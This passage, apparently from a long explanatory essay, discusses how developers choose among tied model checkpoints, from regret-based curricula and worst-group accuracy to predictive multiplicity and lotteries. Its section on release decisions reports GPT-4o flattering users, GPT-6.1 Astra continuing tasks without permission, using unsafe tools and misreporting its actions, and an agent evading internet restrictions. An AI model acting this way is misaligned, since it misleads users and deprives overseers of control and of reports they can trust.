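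Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR, a standard method that stores high-regret levels and trains on them, and with a version of robust PLR that stores low-return levels instead. When half the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, robust PLR ended up training almost exclusively on those and did worse than ReMiDi on a standard set of ordinary mazes. ReMiDi also did better when the adversary could blindfold the agent, although robust PLR's agents still solved many of the test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

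The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The adversary decides whether the agent can see which one. The agent wins or loses 1 if it can see the answer and 10 if it can't. Guessing among hidden levers has a regret of about 19.7, whereas even an agent that always pulls the wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2. An agent can therefore minimize its maximum regret without using the visible answer. ReMiDi and robust PLR both found the hidden lever about 1.5% of the time, the rate for random guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi was always right, while robust PLR still did no better than random guessing.

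In the last experiment, simulated robots had to walk forward while the adversary disturbed their movements. The adversary could instead set a task in which the robot had to guess an action, with 10,000 at stake. The table shows the walking score measured without disturbances, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Low-return levels | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
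| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The differences are large, but the researchers designed all the tasks to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that irreducible regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy could do well on every level or because the methods only estimated regret roughly. ReMiDi also needs to know whether a given history could have occurred on an earlier level. The researchers could compute this exactly in their experiments, but in a realistic application it would probably have to be estimated.

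### What each method keeps and what it improves

| | Best-effort policies | Bayesian level-perfect policies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case measured by | Lowest return | Highest regret |
| Held fixed | The worst-case return | Behaviour in every history the earlier levels can produce |
| Improved next | The best-case return | The highest regret on the remaining levels |
| Can another policy dominate the result? | No | Sometimes |

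The best-effort method lets the agent change its behaviour even in the worst environment, as long as its return there doesn't fall. ReMiDi's rule is stricter because it preserves the behaviour itself. Suppose the agent can turn in a T-maze in two ways that work equally well there, but one earns more in a third level that looks the same. If the agent happens to learn the other way in the first round, later rounds can't correct it, and the final policy is dominated.

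ReMiDi is the more cautious method on the levels it can still improve, since it always reduces the largest remaining regret. This resembles leximin, except that ReMiDi skips levels the agent can't distinguish from earlier ones. As a next step, Beukman and colleagues suggest full leximin on regret, which would prevent dominated results.

Later work on environment design has often changed the adversary's goal instead. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes regret stagnation as one of several practical problems with regret, and gives "learnability" as a leading alternative. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is

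p × (1 − p)

Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses it to choose training levels, citing evidence that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. The measure would help in the lever game, where hidden levers score only 0.015. But an agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so T-mazes would get the maximum score of 0.25 although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still treats training as a minimax-regret game, in which an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions.

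### Preparing several policies

A designer who will learn more about the environment later may not have to choose a single policy now. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the true environment becomes known just before the agent starts. A rescue team, for example, might train for a few plans and pick one after inspecting the site. The aim is to find k policies such that, in every possible environment, at least one has low regret. For the T-mazes, two policies are enough. One turns left, the other turns right, and both solve ordinary mazes, so the largest regret falls from 1.0 to 0.

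Finding the best set is NP-hard even for k = 1, but Lutz and colleagues give an exact search method. In every benchmark they ran, adding the second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, and often brought it close to zero.

Engelen and colleagues study environments that the agent must identify while running. In their example, a machine part slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and the controller can use any of nine evenly spaced settings. The chance of success falls with the square of the distance between the setting and p. A single setting of 1/2 has a largest regret of 1/4. This falls to 1/16 with three settings to choose from, and to 1/64 with five.

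These figures assume that the controller always uses the best setting it has. In practice, it must find that setting by trying several and comparing the results, so its return is somewhat lower at first. Unlike the mixture of R and S, which picks a model at random for each request, the controller uses what it has observed. But it needs feedback on how well each policy is doing, and the whole set of policies must be tested before deployment.

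## How developers choose among checkpoints in practice

Researchers who train image and text classifiers have selected models by worst-case scores for years. They compare a model's accuracy on different groups in the data instead of its results on different evaluations, but the max-min rule works the same way. Developers of large language models have published less about how they choose. Their accounts mostly explain which checkpoints they tested and why they did or didn't release a new model.

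### Selecting by worst-group accuracy

Models with almost the same average performance can have very different performance gaps between groups. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with a disease a higher score than a random image without it. For each disease, the AUC varied by at most 0.023 between runs. But the gap between men and women in the share of true cases detected varied by up to 23 percentage points for a single disease. A developer who chose among the 50 models by AUC would leave that gap largely to chance.

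Forde and colleagues also discuss an earlier survey that asked people to choose the fairest of three models for predicting skin cancer. The first was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, the second 90% and 92%, and the third 86% for both. Most people chose the first, which had the highest overall accuracy, although the max-min rule would select the second.

In research on accuracy gaps between groups, the usual worst-case score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group. Researchers compute it on validation data, which the model doesn't train on, and use it to choose checkpoints and training settings. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this practice with 20 training algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on validation data, and repeated the training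 with three random seeds.

Validation data often lacks group labels. In that case, Yang and colleagues selected models by their lowest accuracy on any class, where a class is an answer the model can give, such as "blond" or "not blond". This reduced worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. They also compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point.

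| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | CelebA (faces) | CheXpert (X-rays) | CivilComments (online comments) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

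Choosing by overall accuracy was much worse on most datasets, while the first three rules gave similar results. The losses also varied widely between models. On CelebA, the loss of 5.0 points under the first rule had a standard deviation of 6.3.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. A developer who selects a model by worst-group accuracy alone can therefore end up with lower worst-case precision. This matters in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

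The paper's selection protocol specifies which score to maximise but not how to break ties. Ties were likely on at least one dataset, NICO++, which contains 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass or water. The researchers set aside 25 validation images for each combination, so accuracy on each one could only change in steps of four percentage points. On the test data, two of the algorithms had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% in all three training runs, so six models tied.

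### Removing dominated models first

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, made the selection rule itself part of the experiment. They trained over 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets and compared three rules:

- Overall performance: choose the model with the best result on all patients together.
- Minimax Pareto: remove dominated models, then choose the one with the highest worst-group AUC.
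- Distance to optimal: imagine a model that matches the best AUC any candidate achieved for each group, and choose the candidate closest to it.

The second rule combines dominance with the max-min rule. In the example, it still leaves P, R and S tied, and Zong and colleagues don't say how to break such a tie. They would need a further rule less often, because most of their comparisons involve only two groups, such as men and women. If the same group has the lower score under two tied models, only the other group's score can differ, so one model dominates the other unless their scores are identical.

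The third rule selects T, which is 16 points from the imaginary best model. S is 33 points away, P and Q about 41, and R 44. R, the leximin winner, comes last because the distance depends on every shortfall, and R is 35 points behind S in helpfulness.

Zong and colleagues compared the rules on 18 combinations of a dataset and a patient characteristic, using models trained to minimise average error. For worst-group AUC on test data, minimax Pareto had an average rank of 1.49, against 2.53 for selecting by overall performance. The difference was statistically significant, and overall AUC did not fall significantly. But the median gain was less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

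On one dataset of 384 eye scans, selecting the model by minimax Pareto gave a worst-group AUC of 91.4, compared with 98.3 when selecting by overall performance. The validation set had only about 38 scans, divided between two age groups, so a few patients could have determined which model was selected.

### Keeping the first or the last of equal checkpoints

The choice of checkpoint matters most when performance changes sharply during training. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied two common ways of helping a classifier learn a rare class, showing it examples of that class more often and giving those examples more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, and the final models were no better than those trained without either method. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted to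 a small group because they trained repeatedly on its few examples. In CelebA, that group is blond men, who appear in under 1% of the training images.

They trained every model to completion, including the CelebA models, which they trained for about three times as many steps as usual, so they had no checkpoints to choose among and no ties to break. They report that carefully tuned early stopping, which ends training before performance declines, appears to prevent most of the damage.

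Early stopping needs a rule for tied scores. *MEDFAIR* stops training if the worst-group AUC on validation data doesn't improve for five epochs (passes through the training data). A checkpoint that only equals the previous best doesn't count as an improvement, so five ties in a row would end the run.

A program that saves the best checkpoint so far needs a similar convention. If it replaces the saved checkpoint only when the new score is strictly higher, it keeps the first of several tied checkpoints. If it also accepts an equal score, it keeps the last. Suppose P, Q, R and S are successive checkpoints from one training run. The first convention selects P and the second selects S, although both consider only the lowest score. The choice between two very different models would depend on whether the code uses > or >=, much as the policy PRISM returned depended on the order of actions in an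 input file.

In training runs like those of LaBonte and colleagues, keeping the first tied checkpoint is probably safer, because a later one has had more time to overfit, though their study didn't compare tied checkpoints. A developer who wants to use leximin or a priority order has to save all the tied checkpoints with their full score vectors, because a program that keeps only one file deletes the others before anyone can compare them.

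### Snapshots in Anthropic's system cards

The classifiers in these studies are small by current standards, and researchers can retrain them dozens of times. A company training a frontier language model has far fewer complete training runs to compare, but it can test several snapshots from one run. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers the same kinds of snapshot as its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested these snapshots to see how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks developed during training.

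Different snapshots again did best in different areas, so Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its assessment of the model's capabilities, and many of its tests for dangerous capabilities used whichever snapshot scored highest. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the same approach for chemical and biological risks, reporting the highest score from any snapshot on each test as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling".

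Such a ceiling may not describe any real snapshot. Suppose one snapshot solves 40% of a set of biology tasks and 20% of a set of cyber tasks, while another solves 30% and 35%. The ceilings are 40% and 35%, although no snapshot reached both. That is reasonable for a risk assessment, where the company wants to avoid underestimating what the model could do. Taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true ceiling, which is an error on the cautious side. Ties don't matter for this purpose, because snapshots that share the highest score give the same ceiling.

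Choosing a snapshot to release is a different problem, because the company must pick one model with all its strengths and weaknesses. The ceilings can't help with this, since they combine results from several snapshots. Both cards state that the results come from the final version of the model unless otherwise specified. But "final" could mean the last snapshot of training or the one Anthropic preferred after comparing several, and the cards' descriptions of the evaluation process don't make clear which.

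The Sonnet 4.6 card's section on the release decision covers which set of safeguards the model needs, but doesn't explain why Anthropic released that snapshot instead of another. For Sonnet 5, the company bases its final judgment of risk on the capabilities of the "production release candidates" and on trends during training. The plural suggests that there can be more than one serious candidate, but the judgment is about risk, not how to choose between them.

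### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a release decision that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

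OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated "offline" evaluations of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good.
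- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.
- In A/B tests, which compare two versions with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease was enough to hold back a model that had done well on everything else. It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

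Applying a strict max-min rule to the automated scores would not have prevented the mistake, because the only evidence about the area the tests missed was the testers' impressions, which had no scores to rank. Similarly, in the example, S would have won outright with a lowest score of 62 if the developer had left out the honesty test, even though S is the least honest of the five candidates.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. This works like a pass mark, except that people may have to decide without a precise score whether a model passes.

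In the GPT-4o decision, OpenAI was choosing between releasing an update and keeping the existing model, not among tied checkpoints. OpenAI says it often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into a single updated model and evaluates that for launch. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the new model must be better than the existing one or only as good, which would matter if the two tied.

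### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in telling users what work it had done.

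Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported its own actions. (A training incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on internet access, involved a different model.) GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task became hard, an improvement in what OpenAI calls "model laziness". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that this improvement did not make up for the failures.

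This was a failure to meet a standard, not a tie. OpenAI appears to have applied something like a pass mark, so gains in one area could not offset a shortfall in another. That approach is consistent with its 2025 commitment to let behaviour problems block a launch, although the two decisions concerned very different models and risks.

However, Jain also said that anything involving safety and alignment requires a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The "bar" may therefore be a judgment about the right balance rather than a fixed test score. All four articles draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so they aren't independent evidence of how OpenAI reached its decision. The company plans to investigate the cause of the decline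 and keep refining the underlying model.

### What remains undisclosed

These accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to reconstruct a choice between checkpoints. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o omits the scores of the update and the model it replaced, and the coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra omits the standard that the model missed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had an earlier snapshot of GPT-6.1 that stayed within its limits more reliably. In its descriptions of the process, Anthropic explains why it tests several snapshots but doesn't say how many it seriously considered for release or how it would choose between two with equal results.

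These documents therefore do not show whether either company ranks release candidates by their worst score, by an average or by discussion among staff. A company may have a detailed private rule, or may rarely face a tie because it has only one finished candidate.

Forde and colleagues argue that developers should disclose how they selected a model and why, so that others can hold them accountable. For tied checkpoints, this would mean publishing all of each release candidate's scores and the reason for the choice. A reader could then see, for example, that a developer who released S had accepted an honesty score 18 points below R's in return for 35 more points in helpfulness.

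## Whether the remaining choice is arbitrary

Once a developer has ruled out Q, different reasonable rules can select P, R or S. Whether that makes the final choice arbitrary depends on why the candidates tie. They may be equally good, the evidence may be too weak to tell them apart, or their strengths may be too different to compare.

### Picking and choosing

Two copies of the same checkpoint are equally good, because nothing the developer cares about favours either. P and T are a point apart on jailbreaks, and only a longer test could show which one resists them better. More testing would not help the developer choose between R and S, because the developer already knows that R is more honest and S more helpful.

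The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish picking from choosing. People choose when they prefer one option, and pick when they have no preference but must take something. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans picks one. She has a reason to take a can but not to take that particular one, and looking for a reason would waste her time.

A tie under the max-min rule doesn't by itself justify picking arbitrarily among P, Q, R and S, because the rule compares only their lowest scores. Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that nothing is simply better than something else, only better in some respect, such as creativity or beauty. The four candidates tie in respect of their lowest score, but the developer presumably cares about the whole model. A developer who would pay even a small sum to replace Q with P is not indifferent between them and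 shouldn't pick arbitrarily. Doing so would be reasonable only if the lowest score were all that mattered, for example because a customer's contract paid according to that score alone.

### Testing whether a tie means equality

Philosophers have an argument for checking whether two options that seem tied are really equal. In an example by Joseph Raz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers were not equally good. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument and gives its general form:

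1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The candidates in the example fit this pattern, because P is the same as Q with two more points on refusals. Suppose a developer compares Q and R and concludes that neither is better overall. If Q and R were equally good, P would have to be better than R. But R is far more resistant to jailbreaks and more honest, and two points on refusals hardly seem enough to make P better overall. A developer who agrees can't consistently consider Q and R equally good.

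One reply is that either Q or R is better, but the developer doesn't know which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and jasmine tea. You can know everything relevant about how they taste to you, find neither better, and still not prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the coffee. This answer is less convincing for AI models, because nobody knows how much harm a successful jailbreak does as surely as they know how a drink tastes to them. Records of misuse or complaints from users could change the developer's mind. So some of the difficulty in comparing R with S probably comes from ignorance, which the developer can try to reduce before applying any tie-breaking rule.

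Another reply, which the philosopher John Broome defends, is that "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that R is better than S.

Chang thinks such options are comparable by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". If S's scores were lowered one point at a time, on one test at a time, R would eventually beat it on all five. R would then be plainly better, so the two models would be comparable. If a one-point change on one test can't make comparable models incomparable, R and the original S must be comparable too. Chang admits that her arguments resemble the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference. She argues that they don't depend on vagueness as the puzzle does, but other philosophers dispute the step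 from small changes to large ones.

These views lead to different advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories hold that a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as every alternative. By that standard, the developer can't justify releasing P, R or S if they can't be ranked even as equals. Amartya Sen's weaker standard requires only that no alternative is better, which permits all three and still excludes Q. Chang would also allow a choice among options on a par, and thinks that people can create a reason to stay with one by committing themselves to it.

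Without such a commitment, a series of permissible choices can leave users worse off. Suppose P is the current model. The developer replaces it with R, which is neither better nor worse, and later replaces R with Q on the same grounds. Users have lost two points on refusals and gained nothing. Broome proposes treating the choice of R over P as also a choice of R over anything worse than P. The developer should then reject Q, unless it now thinks that replacing P was a mistake.

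*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes the industry's concern with "churn", the change in a model's predictions from one version to the next. If accuracy doesn't improve, churn needlessly disrupts systems that customers have built around the earlier model. This gives a developer a reason to keep the current model when a new one only ties with it, but this reason doesn't apply to a first release.

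### Choosing the rule after seeing the scores

There are three arguments for calling tie-breaking arbitrary. First, reasonable rules select different models. Leximin selects R, the average selects S, and putting refusals first selects P. Second, each rule needs a premise that the max-min rule doesn't supply, such as a rate of exchange between honesty and coding, or a ranking of the tests by importance. Third, a developer who has already seen the scores can look for a rule that gives the result it wants.

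This freedom is almost unlimited. Suppose the developer divides each test score by a target for that test, which seems a sensible way to allow for differences in difficulty, and selects the candidate with the highest minimum. If the developer uses a favourite model's own scores as the targets, the favourite gets exactly 100% on every test. A rival would have to match or beat the favourite on every test to have a minimum of at least 100%, so an undominated favourite can't lose. The table shows each candidate's lowest percentage of target.

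| Targets copied from | P | Q | R | S | T | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 98 | 83 | 86 | 98 | P |
| Q | 100 | 100 | 83 | 86 | 98 | P, Q |
| R | 80 | 80 | 100 | 77 | 79 | R |
| S | 76 | 76 | 63 | 100 | 95 | S |
| T | 77 | 77 | 64 | 67 | 100 | T |

A developer could present any of these sets of targets as a judgment about what users need. Only Q can't win outright.

Q's failure also shows that part of the decision isn't arbitrary. Anyone who trusts the tests enough to apply the max-min rule already accepts the premise for removing dominated candidates.

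The developer's reason for using the max-min rule can narrow the choice further. If it believes that no strength makes up for a serious weakness, the second-lowest score matters for the same reason as the lowest, and leximin is the natural next step. If it wanted every score to reach an acceptable level, it can reasonably choose among the tied candidates by average. If it was worried about an attacker who looks for the weakest safeguard, jailbreak resistance should probably come first. The choice of tie-breaking rule is therefore not arbitrary for a developer that can say which of these reasons it had, but a developer may have had several or never settled on one.

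Committing to a rule in advance prevents the developer from choosing one after seeing which model it selects. The developer also needs to fix the list of tests, their grouping, any targets and the width of any tolerance band, because leximin can give a different result if the developer divides one test into two, and targets can favour any undominated model. It should also say what happens if candidates still tie. Even then, a developer who knows how earlier checkpoints scored can often guess which rule will favour the next one. An advance rule may also select a model with a fault that nobody anticipated, so the developer may want to reserve the right to override the rule, on condition that it publishes its reason.

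A decision can be arbitrary because no rule constrains it or because there is no good reason for it. Committing to a rule in advance addresses only the first problem, by limiting the developer's discretion. The developer still has to defend the rule itself. For example, the program PRISM settled ties between policies by the order of actions in an input file, a fixed procedure that had nothing to do with which policy was better.

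### When equally accurate models disagree about people

Models that tie on a score can still treat individuals differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity or, following work by Black, Raghavan and Barocas, model multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) illustrate it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Each of four models gets every case in a different group wrong and all the other cases right. All four are 75% accurate, yet any two disagree on 50 cases, and the prediction for every case depends on which model the developer uses. Standard statistical methods of breaking ties aim at better accuracy on new data, but choosing among these four models cannot improve accuracy.

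Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. In the four-group example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues measured how much predictions differ among models of similar accuracy on COMPAS, a well-known dataset for predicting whether people will commit another crime. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen. Marx and colleagues argue that these people should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result.

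For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy limits how much two models can disagree, because one of them must be wrong wherever they do. If the best model has error rate e and its competitors are allowed an extra ε, then

discrepancy ≤ 2e + ε

Two models can disagree on at most 11% of cases when the error rate is 5% and the margin is 1%, but on up to 80% when the error rate is 40%, even with no margin. P and Q each fail 40% of the jailbreak tests, and the table of scores doesn't show whether they fail the same ones. If they fail entirely different ones, replacing P with Q would change the result for 80% of the prompts but leave the score at 60.

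In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single model exposes some patients to outcomes that depend on a random seed, the number that sets the random steps in training. It adds that disagreement among models can help doctors find bias and mistakes that would go unnoticed with a single model.

Language models show the same effect. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) opens with an example in which two versions of a model, fine-tuned with different seeds, are both 60% accurate but give the same answer only 20% of the time. This is the lowest possible overlap, because two models that are each right 60% of the time must both be right on at least 20% of the questions. In experiments on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks, the researchers found that both overall scores and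 individual answers varied significantly across seeds.

Larger models trained with different seeds may differ less from one another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how such models predict the next piece of text. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. The models agreed sooner on common and grammatical words than on rare words and those that carry most of the meaning. So two large models might agree closely on average and still differ on unusual requests, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

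Developers can also try to remove the disagreements instead of choosing between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes methods for correcting training examples that no good model can predict, using validation data to find and fix local biases, and adjusting pairs of models where they conflict. Developers can then train one simple model to reproduce the corrected predictions. This approach makes sense when models disagree because some of them are wrong. It would not settle a choice between R and S if their differences reflected a real trade-off between honesty and helpfulness.

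### One system across a whole sector

People affected by an arbitrary choice may feel that the developer has wronged them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. Suppose an employer uses a hiring program that rejects good applicants for no sensible reason. The employer is pursuing its own aims badly, but applicants have no general right to have it pursue those aims well. They do have a complaint if the employer discriminates by race or breaks a promise about how it will decide, but then the wrong lies in the discrimination or the broken promise rather than in the arbitrariness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on Creel and Hellman's work.

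The argument changes if many employers use the same program, because an applicant it misjudges is then shut out of most jobs in the field instead of one. Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs a justification and that an arbitrary program has none. Even an accurate program might not be sufficiently justified, because helping employers pursue their aims may not justify so much harm to one person. According to Jain and colleagues, over 60% of the hundred largest US companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. The problem can also arise with competing suppliers if they train their programs on the same data.

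A widely used language model could have a similar effect. If S tends to answer dishonestly on some subject, people who ask about that subject may get dishonest answers from every product built on S. The developer then needs a better reason for choosing between S and R than if only one small company used the model.

### Lotteries and their critics

Jain and colleagues conclude that decisions about scarce goods should often be partly random. They rely on Broome's account of fairness, in which people have claims to a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one outright ignores the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance. Broome extends this to unequal claims. A patient with a 49% chance of survival has almost as strong a claim as one with a 51% chance, so both should be in the lottery. The lottery should give better odds to people with stronger claims.

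Random decisions also spread the effects of error. If three employers each have one place and use the same model to choose between two equally good applicants, one applicant gets three offers and the other gets none. If each employer tosses a coin instead, each applicant has only a one in eight chance of getting no offer.

Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects that a weighted lottery could be very unfair if claims differ greatly. A patient with a 1% chance of survival might win the kidney over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed outright and only those near the cut-off enter the draw. In one simulation with places for a quarter of the applicants, this reduced the expected benefit by 2%. But when there were more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by more than 20%.

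They also tested a lottery based on disagreement between models. Using Swiss data on unemployed people, they trained 11 versions of a model to predict who would still be out of work after a year. People whom every version ranked in the top quarter got help outright. For others, the chance of getting help depended on how many versions ranked them there. With one type of model, the lottery covered 32% of the places, and the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery like this can't help people whom no version ranks in the top quarter.

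In a survey reported in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), participants strongly disliked resolving multiplicity with random decisions and were more comfortable with using a more complex model. The paper suggests that machine learning may lead people to expect a best answer to exist. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that the losers of a lottery deserve a reason, so a decision-maker can't justify the outcome by the draw alone. Some critics would allow lotteries only when claims are exactly equal, and others see no moral difference between a lottery and other arbitrary methods. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, defends lotteries against both of these objections.

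Jain and colleagues limit their argument to scarce goods. They reject lotteries in criminal trials, for example, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how they compare with others. Chatbot answers usually aren't scarce, since a good answer for one user doesn't take one away from another. Fairness therefore gives little reason to choose randomly between R and S for ordinary requests, even though a mixture can raise the lowest expected score. The case for a lottery is stronger if an employer uses the models to decide which applicants get interviews.

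### A duty to search for less discriminatory models

Model multiplicity may also let developers choose a model that treats groups more equally than others with the same accuracy. Under the disparate impact doctrine in US discrimination law, a firm may have to justify a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that the plaintiff can answer this justification by pointing to an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact.

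*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to look for less discriminatory alternatives themselves before using a model in employment, housing or credit. A firm will struggle to argue that its model is necessary if an equally accurate one would do less harm, and multiplicity means that one almost always exists. The paper proposes that a firm defending its model in court should have to show that it made a reasonable search, and that new regulations should require such a search.

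Critics worry that such a search would never end, because training one more model might always reveal a better one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models only while the expected reduction in disparity from another one is worth the effort. The returns fall quickly if new models differ only by chance. If disparities are normally distributed, going from ten models to twenty raises the best model's expected lead over the average one from 1.54 to only 1.87 standard deviations.

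Such a duty would give the developer a reason from outside the evaluation suite to choose between tied candidates, since it would have to prefer whichever one treats protected groups most equally. But the duty applies only to models that serve the firm's goals equally well, and a tie on the worst score doesn't show that they do. A firm that wants a coding assistant could argue that R, which scores 76 in coding, can't replace S, which scores 96. If the firm wants a model to screen job applicants, S's lead in coding is a much weaker justification for a larger disparity between groups.
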